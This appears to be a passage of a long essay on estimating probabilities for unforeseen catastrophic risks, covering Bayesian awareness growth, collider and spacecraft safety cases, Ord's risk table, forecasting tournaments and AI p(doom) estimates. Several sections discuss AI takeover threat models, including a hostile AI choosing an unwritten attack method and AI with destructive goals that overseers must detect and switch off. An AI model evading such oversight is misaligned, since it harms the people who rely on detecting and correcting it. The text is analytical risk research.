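Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example in which a missing possibility overturns a result that had looked almost certain. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is one in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started with even odds, she should now be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless.

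She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she gives this the same prior probability as each of the other two explanations, her credence in "careless kitchen, sound strips" falls to 0.03%. Equal starting odds are generous to contamination, but if she had thought it only a hundredth as likely to begin with, it would still come out about 30 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her arithmetic was right, but the 99.99997% was correct only on the assumption that one of her two original explanations was true.

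Bayes' theorem has no step for adding a new cause to the list of possibilities. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, under which people who become aware of a new possibility should keep the old ones in the same proportions. Suppose engineers who gave 5% to the battery and 3% to the software realise that the implant's seal might leak, and give that 10%. The first two figures shrink to 4.5% and 2.7%, which keeps their ratio at five to three. The rule gives no way to set the 10%.

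In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one example, a person wonders whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. The person then realises that the language used in the film might be easy or difficult. Easy language seems more likely because the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and the person associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore seems more probable relative to a comedy than it did before.

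In another example, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house and suspects an affair. A third person suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, though both were on the list from the start. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a new possibility can change how people understand the old ones, so no general rule can identify which beliefs should stay unchanged.

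The food inspector's case supports them. If she compares "careful kitchen, sound strips" with "careless kitchen, sound strips", the ratio stays above three million to one, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But if she asks only whether the kitchen is careless, the odds drop from three million to one to roughly even, because contaminated strips reveal nothing about the kitchen. Whether the rule holds depends on how she describes the possibilities. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples by splitting the process into two stages, in which people would first work out how the new list relates to the old one and then assign probabilities to it.

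Economists have since loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who is even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may abandon them altogether when they become aware of something new.

Schipper's case seems the most realistic one for lists of catastrophes. Suppose a biologist gave 1% to unlisted biological dangers and then learned about mirror bacteria. If the probability of the new danger comes out of that 1%, which the philosopher John Earman described as "shaving off" a piece of the catch-all, less than 1% remains for everything still unlisted. Earman worried that each later discovery would have to start with a smaller probability than the last, until a new theory had little chance however good it was. But the biologist also has a reason to raise the probability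 of unlisted dangers, because a list that missed one serious danger may have missed others.

### A range in place of a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's problem with an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism, which gives the residual class an unknown probability *τ* between 0 and 1. Each named hypothesis gets its usual probability multiplied by (1 − *τ*). When a scientist compares two named hypotheses, *τ* cancels out, so the scientist can ignore the residual class in everyday work. If a new hypothesis turns up, the scientist takes its starting probability out of *τ*, as if the hypothesis had been listed all along, and then checks it against the evidence already collected.

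They accept that this has a price. The method tells people what to believe only on the supposition that the truth is on their current list. In the example of the implant, if the listed faults add up to 8% when the list is complete, the full chance that the device is lethal is

*τ* + (1 − *τ*) × 0.08.

If the engineers say that *τ* is no more than 10%, the answer is a range from 8% to 17.2%. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence. Giving the range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it may be enough for a regulator who would refuse anything above 5% or accept anything below 20%. But the 10% limit is a guess about unlisted faults, and without it the range is 8% to 100%.

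If *τ* could have any value before the evidence comes in, it can still have any value afterwards. Suppose a test lowers the odds of an unlisted fault by a factor of 20. Someone who began at 50% drops to about 5%, but someone who began at 99.99% is still at 99.8%. To learn from evidence, people have to rule out some starting values, and the rules of probability don't determine which.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that the objections to the residual class fail and that ordinary Bayesianism can handle new possibilities well. On this view, becoming aware of something new means dividing a possibility that was already there. For example, a person who has never heard of short stories might wonder whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. "Neither" already covers short stories, and the person later learns to distinguish them from the other things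 it covers.

This account sensibly describes what happens to the list, and it lets people give the residual class an ordinary credence. They still need grounds for the figure, such as the garage's records of cars that would not start, and there are no such records for human extinction.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Assessors sometimes have a precise, calculated figure for a risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a very small calculated risk has its own hidden residual class, the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

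Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or not, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report provides only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose it calculates a risk of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed (10⁻³), and the risk is one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) if it is. Then

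P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for each of the two unknown terms, which raises the total to just over one in a million. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change either result.

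The correction matters most for extreme estimates. With the same two unknown terms, a calculated risk of 10% only changes to 9.99%. Very high estimates fall further. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 95%, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the chance of extinction would be 10% if it were flawed, the overall chance is 78%. Anyone who applies the formula to reassuring calculations about colliders should also apply it to confident predictions of doom.

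The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate than the other unknown term. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on the arithmetic. Both figures come from medicine, and physicists may make fewer mistakes.

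An argument can also fail at three levels, and Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of each failure separately. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as it did before the Castle Bravo bomb test. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

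### The colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to two particle accelerators. Before the one at Brookhaven started up, some people feared it might produce strangelets, clumps of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

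Some evidence suggests that the concern was justified. Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that no one could have observed any other outcome. Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw. But if Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk, the original reasoning was better than they thought, and their main example of an overlooked error is weaker.

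The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was more careful. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000.

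Ord and colleagues still thought this was not enough. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk from a flawed argument had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

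The 0.15% is the weak point in their case. It would mean that about one in 670 flawed safety arguments is about a machine that would destroy the planet. Most flawed safety arguments probably concern things that are safe anyway, so the true share could be far smaller. But nobody has the data to show this, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the number should be. The number is again a probability for the residual class, because it covers the danger from whatever the physicists failed to consider.

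Critics replied that by this standard dropping a pencil would be too risky, since nobody can prove that it will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. For colliders, people had proposed mechanisms. Deciding where to apply a method meant to allow for unknown errors therefore still depends on known mechanisms. The implant falls between the pencil and the collider, because nobody can describe a lethal fault but nearly everyone would carry the device.

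### Errors that show up as disagreement

Physicists can estimate the size of unknown errors when they have measured the same thing in several independent ways. If the results disagree by more than their stated margins of error allow, at least one measurement has a source of error that someone overlooked. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods that use such disagreements.

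William Press's 1996 method treats every measurement as either good or worthless. It estimates from the data how often measurements are good, and uses the researcher's prior beliefs where a measurement is worthless. A 2018 method by José Luis Bernal and John Peacock instead assumes that every measurement contains some truth but may be off by an unknown amount, and that its margin of error may be too narrow.

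Hatfield tried both methods on the masses of the dark matter clumps that surround galaxies, the production of matter from colliding light, and the energy a laser needs to ignite nuclear fusion. The methods usually about doubled the uncertainty around the central estimate. They raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude, and the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. For the fusion example, Hatfield started from an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take one, and used the failures of earlier predictions to judge how reliable it was.

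| Method | Range with a 90% chance of containing the answer, in megajoules |
|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian calculation | 9 to 12 |
| Press | 7 to 33 |
| Bernal and Peacock | 4 to 73 |

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California used about 2 megajoules of laser energy to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser had delivered. That input is below all three ranges. This is not a fair test of the methods, because Hatfield picked the 10 megajoules only to show how they work. It does show that a surprise can go the opposite way from earlier ones, which in laser fusion had mostly raised physicists' estimates of the energy needed.

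Hatfield warns that both methods are also models and may misdescribe how unknown errors arise. They are also hard to apply to an unlisted cause of extinction, because nobody has several independent measurements of that risk to compare. When Press's method discards a measurement, the researcher is left with their earlier belief about the risk, which is the number that was missing.

### Scenario writers and insurers

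In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose to reduce the number of unimagined causes by paying people to imagine them. Their model for catastrophic AI risks sorts events into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Events can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but not back.

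The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Nobody has carried out such an attack, but the details let insurers count the buildings and workers in its path.

In the proposed version, one team writes a detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen (*λ*) and how much it would cost on average (*ξ*). The organisers add the expected loss per year, *λ* × *ξ*, to the estimates for other imagined events and for past ones, publish the total, and commission another scenario.

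Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit the effect of a vivid story. However frightening the writers make a scenario, the underwriters can still judge it extremely unlikely. The precaution is reasonable because naming a cause can greatly raise people's estimates, but the underwriters also read the story, so it may still influence them.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who relies mainly on past events and notices only a share *π* of the imagined risk. Such an analyst's estimate is too low by

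(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*.

Suppose underwriters expect one attack every 200 years, costing $400 billion. The expected loss is then $2 billion a year, but an analyst who notices only a quarter of that risk counts $0.5 billion a year.

But the formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the true expected loss is $0.5 billion, the analyst is exactly right and the underwriters' estimate is four times too high. In the basic model, the underwriters' errors average out to zero, but Carpenter and colleagues also find that when everyone involved is too anxious, the process can trigger restrictions that the real risk would not justify.

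The model also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it, and that disasters arrive at random, so one attack doesn't make another more likely. The paper acknowledges that real attacks often come in clusters, but suggests that the main idea would still hold in a more complicated model. That seems right, since people can prepare for an event only after somebody has thought of it.

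Unimagined events get no estimate. Each new scenario removes one of them, but nobody knows how many there were or how dangerous the rest are. Carpenter and colleagues accept that such events remain but leave them out of the published total. They warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate the danger from the rest. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because a hostile AI might choose a method that no one had written about.

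## Numbers that have been given for unlisted causes

Carpenter and colleagues give no number for unlisted causes, but others do. Engineers have the best grounds for doing so, because they can compare their predictions for a machine with what later happened to it.

### What NASA's engineers add

Engineers estimate the chance of losing a spacecraft by listing the sequences of faults that could destroy it, giving each a probability and adding them up. A sequence missing from the list counts as zero. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose correcting the sum:

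total risk = known risk × (1 + *m*).

Here *m* is the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk. If *m* is 4, a calculated risk of 1 in 500 per flight becomes 1 in 100.

Benjamin and colleagues looked at the Space Shuttle to find realistic values of *m*. In 1982 a contractor put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, and a year later another analyst put it at 1 in 35. After the Columbia accident of 2003, NASA analysts built a much fuller model and used it to recalculate the risk of every earlier flight. They found that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. Benjamin and colleagues then left out what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to estimate the risk a careful study would have found beforehand. The risk calculated in hindsight was about five times that estimate just before Challenger's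 last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight.

But NASA knew about the causes of both accidents beforehand. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. The Shuttle's ratio therefore measures errors in estimating the risk from listed faults, and is poor evidence of how much danger comes from faults nobody has thought of.

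The ratio of early risk to known risk varies widely among other rockets. Among the launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets hurriedly, and the early risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta's early risk was almost the same as its known risk because it descended from the Thor, whose faults had already been exposed when five of its ten launches failed in its first year. Engineers fixed each fault after it caused a failure, and the loss rate typically halved in about 40 flights.

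From this record, Benjamin and colleagues suggest the following allowances, simplified here:

| Value of *m* | Kind of system |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with a failure rate that has levelled off |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still ahead of cost |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety |
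| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, and technology far beyond the designers' experience |

A company rushing the heart implant to market would use an *m* of about 4. If its engineers calculated that 1 device in 10,000 would fail each year, they should plan for 1 in 2,000.

### Reactor accidents that were not on the list

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of incomplete lists earlier. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind for power stations, and it put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that nobody could tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that its margins of error were much too narrow. The panel accepted that no list of accident sequences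 can be complete, and asked analysts to show instead that whatever they had left out was likely to add little to the risk. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast of 1 in 20,000. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the rate was ten times the forecast. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. The study that made the forecast had not allowed for the poor instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and risk studies did not yet cover the kind of actions the operators took at Chernobyl.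 Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the forecast.

Three accidents are too few to establish that the ratio of actual to forecast accidents is four. If the forecast had been exactly right, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time. The forecast also concerned American reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that American regulators would not have licensed. The forecast was probably too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

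The ratios are even less useful for extinction, because engineers obtained them by watching rockets and reactors fail, fixing the faults and watching again. Multiplying the known risk also makes sense only if the unknown risks are related to it, as they often are in engineering. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle for damage in orbit, which protected them from meteoroids as well as foam. But tracking asteroids more carefully doesn't reduce the risk from a technology that nobody has invented. The multiplication can also give a probability above 100% when the known risk is large. For example, someone who gives the named causes of extinction 25% and uses an *m* of 4 gets a total of 125%.

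### Ord's 1 in 30

The best-known figure for unlisted causes comes from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance that each of a series of hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, so his figures for extinction alone would be lower. The four largest are:

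| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other named human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

The last entry covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and extreme scientific experiments. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, so he thinks something nobody has foreseen is about 33 times as likely as either to ruin humanity's future.

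If the four largest risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 17.6%.

Without the unforeseen entry it is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 14.7%.

The entry adds about 2.8 percentage points to the total risk, slightly less than its 3.3% probability, because in some futures another catastrophe would have happened anyway. Ord's own total for all risks is 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

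In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord explained how he chose the numbers. He described them as subjective estimates and said that the evidence in the book would not force a reader to accept them. He gave numbers because words like "serious" could mean any probability from one in a million upwards. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He does not break down the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks in this way.

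The closest the interview comes to giving a basis for the estimate is a remark about how recently people discovered the hazards on the list. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and first proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Ord suggests plotting the known risks by date of discovery to see whether discoveries are slowing down, and he sees no particular sign that they are.

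Astronomers estimate how many large asteroids they have missed from how quickly new discoveries are tailing off. The undiscovered ones are dangerous in much the same way as the known ones. Technological hazards vary more, so a similar curve would give an estimate of how many are left to find but would not show whether the next one resembles nuclear war, at 1 in 1,000, or AI, at 1 in 10.

Ord's allowance of 3.3% is small by NASA's standards. It is less than a quarter of the 14.7% for the other three entries, whereas Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the allowance for any new system should be at least equal to its known risk. Ord's figure is not necessarily too low, because his 1 in 10 for AI covers any method an AI might use, including one nobody has thought of. The table therefore already counts much of the danger from unknown mechanisms under AI.

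### Objections to the table

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. For the unforeseen entry, that means a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, which would put the combined risk between 15.7% and 23.3%. A researcher who writes as MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), finds even this range surprisingly narrow and thinks that such estimates may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. MichaelA was also surprised at how high the unforeseen entry was compared with nuclear war, but had no firm view on whether it should be higher or lower, which is understandable because the entry contains nothing to check.

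Others object that smaller disasters should come first. If an engineered pandemic or an unforeseen technology has a 3% chance of destroying humanity, a disaster of the same kind that kills a tenth of humanity should be much more likely, but none has happened. Ord's defenders reply that most of these technologies do not exist yet. That is a fair explanation for the lack of disasters so far, but it also means that a few decades of advanced biotechnology without a major disaster ought to lower the estimate.

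Any ranking of uncertain risks is subject to a statistical problem called the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and every estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one hazard is estimated at 1 in 100 and tops the list, although it is no more dangerous than the rest. The unforeseen entry shares second place in Ord's table. His 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, is mainly about climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI.

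### The tournament and the gap between its medians

A single author's table can't show how much other informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%.

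The superforecasters also estimated the risk from particular causes, with medians of 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to about 0.46%, less than half of the 1% total. The other 0.54% is not necessarily the risk they assigned to unlisted causes, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

Medians do not add up in that way. Imagine three forecasters who each worry about a different cause and give nothing at all to unlisted ones:

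| | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Unlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Third forecaster | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The medians for the three named causes are all zero and the median total is 1%, so the gap is one percentage point even though no forecaster gives any probability to unlisted causes. The gap can also be zero when every forecaster gives unlisted causes some probability. If each forecaster gives 1% to a different pair of the named causes and 1% to unlisted ones, the medians for the three named causes are 1% each and add up to 3%, which is also the median total.

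To measure the risk from unlisted causes, the organisers would have had to ask each forecaster for it directly, or subtract each forecaster's estimates for the named causes from their total before taking the median. The second method would have been awkward in this tournament because the organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in a separate survey. They worried that discussing it publicly might give someone harmful ideas.

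The form of the question may affect estimates more than the choice of forecaster does. In a companion survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute staff member expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Commenters disagreed about whether the difference came from the odds format or from the very unlikely events used as examples.

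The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members take extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. After months of being paid to argue, few of the remaining participants had changed their minds.

### What the first results showed

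In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were by then known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

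Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and their beliefs about long-term risks. It had hoped that the more accurate forecasters would share a view about extinction, which would have been a reason to trust that view. Someone who thinks the superforecasters' 1% estimate is too low can point to their mistakes about AI, but those mistakes were about how capable AI would become, not what a capable AI would do.

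### Gut feelings about AI

Many prominent people give a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, as Hubinger did in September 2026. Axios collected several that month. Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave no figure but thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

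Hinton's admission applies equally to the low and high figures. The figures also measure different things. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, warns that the people it lists define "doom" differently and have different periods in mind.

Yampolskiy's figure is the hardest to defend, because it leaves 1 chance in 10,000 for all the ways humanity might survive combined, including ways nobody has thought of. The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied to particle colliders also applies here. If Yampolskiy's argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 50% in that case, the overall figure falls to about 95%.

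Surveys average many people's estimates instead of relying on one person's feeling. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a 2026 study in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the lowest of the top five was 12.8%, for false or misleading information. The experts gave these figures on the assumption that companies carry on as they are. They thought precautions would lower these chances but still leave them above 10%, which probably explains why Axios elsewhere quoted 12% for dangerous capabilities.

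The estimate for false information can reach 12.8% because a catastrophe in this study could be purely financial, or even an intangible harm to civilisation. The categories also overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, which the experts probably do not believe. The survey is useful for comparing the risks it names, but it contains no estimates for extinction or for causes outside its 24 categories.

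### Estimating doom from the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid the question of how AI would kill people by listing the ways in which humanity might survive instead. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never manage to build an extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
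- **Oversight.** Some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity is doomed only if all four fail. If *s*₁ is the chance that the first succeeds, and each later *s* is the chance that the next succeeds given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

They work out the result for several imaginary people:

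| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people need to be very confident in their survival stories to dismiss the danger, and that modest assumptions give at least a 5% chance of doom. But their definition of doom includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they look a few thousand years ahead. Their 6.25% is therefore a much weaker claim than Hubinger's 10% chance that everyone will be killed within a decade.

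The method also depends on a mechanism more than it seems to. An "extremely powerful" AI is defined as one able to threaten humanity's survival. Someone who doubts that any AI could reach people on remote islands therefore has to count that doubt under "technical plateau", and must think about how the killing would work to put a number on it. RAND's researchers, who studied that question, would probably give "technical plateau" a higher chance if "doom" meant only extinction.

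The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be survival stories nobody has listed. For example, many powerful AI systems with bad goals might stop each other from taking over. A missing story makes the estimate too high, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. He thinks adding a fifth entry for "any other way to survive" would not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of. A catch-all entry for disasters has the same problem. Dung suggests combining the method with the usual one of adding up the chances of described routes to disaster, which gives a lower bound because it misses the routes nobody has described. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

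Cappelen and colleagues reply that their estimate is an upper bound on the risk and that they are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you have allowed for illness, a better invitation and a babysitter who cancels, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison is too generous, because people have experience of friends missing parties but none of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

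If unlisted ways to survive would save humanity in 20% of the cases where the four listed ones fail, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk falls only from 6.25% to 5%. To cut it to a tenth, they would have to work in 90% of those cases. Listing ways to survive is meant to give an upper bound on the risk, and listing routes to disaster a lower bound, but neither bound is secure. Someone who is too hopeful about one of the listed ways to survive can set the upper bound below the true risk, and a vivid route to disaster can push the lower bound too high, as support theory would predict.

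### Whether an unreliable number is better than none

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as physicists do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often to expect a large one, but no such theory covers AI. The only one left is the forecaster's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

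titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees about past data. A trend line through the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does not show that forecasters' estimates of very rare events are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better, because events that rare hardly ever come up. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI could end the world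 are more likely to study it or to enter a forecasting tournament about it.

This is a strong case against relying on any particular figure. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, for example by forbidding companies to release their models openly, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging a risk by refusing to give a number. Suppose regulators could replace everyone's heart implant for $20 billion to remove the risk of a disaster that would cost $20 trillion. On cost alone, replacing the implants is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 1,000. Regulators who decline to estimate the chance and leave the implants in place are acting as if it were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that some restrictions on AI would probably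 increase the danger, and readers have pointed out that this too is a judgement about an unmeasured risk.

The reply is correct, but the implicit number is only a threshold. It shows which side of 1 in 1,000 the regulators have chosen, but does not help them choose. They can also ask experts for something other than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends ways of describing uncertainty about AI without one.

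How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on how high the risk must be to justify a precaution. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both would support a precaution that is justified at any risk above 0.1%. They would disagree about a more burdensome one that is justified only above 2%, and their records so far don't show which of them to believe.

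## How courts, companies and planners treat a risk with no mechanism

Judges, safety officers and emergency planners have to make decisions before forecasters agree on a probability. Courts and companies mostly want a description of how the harm would happen before they consider how likely it is, so they do little about a risk with no known mechanism. Planners can do more, because some defences work whatever the mechanism is.

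### Antibiotics in animal feed

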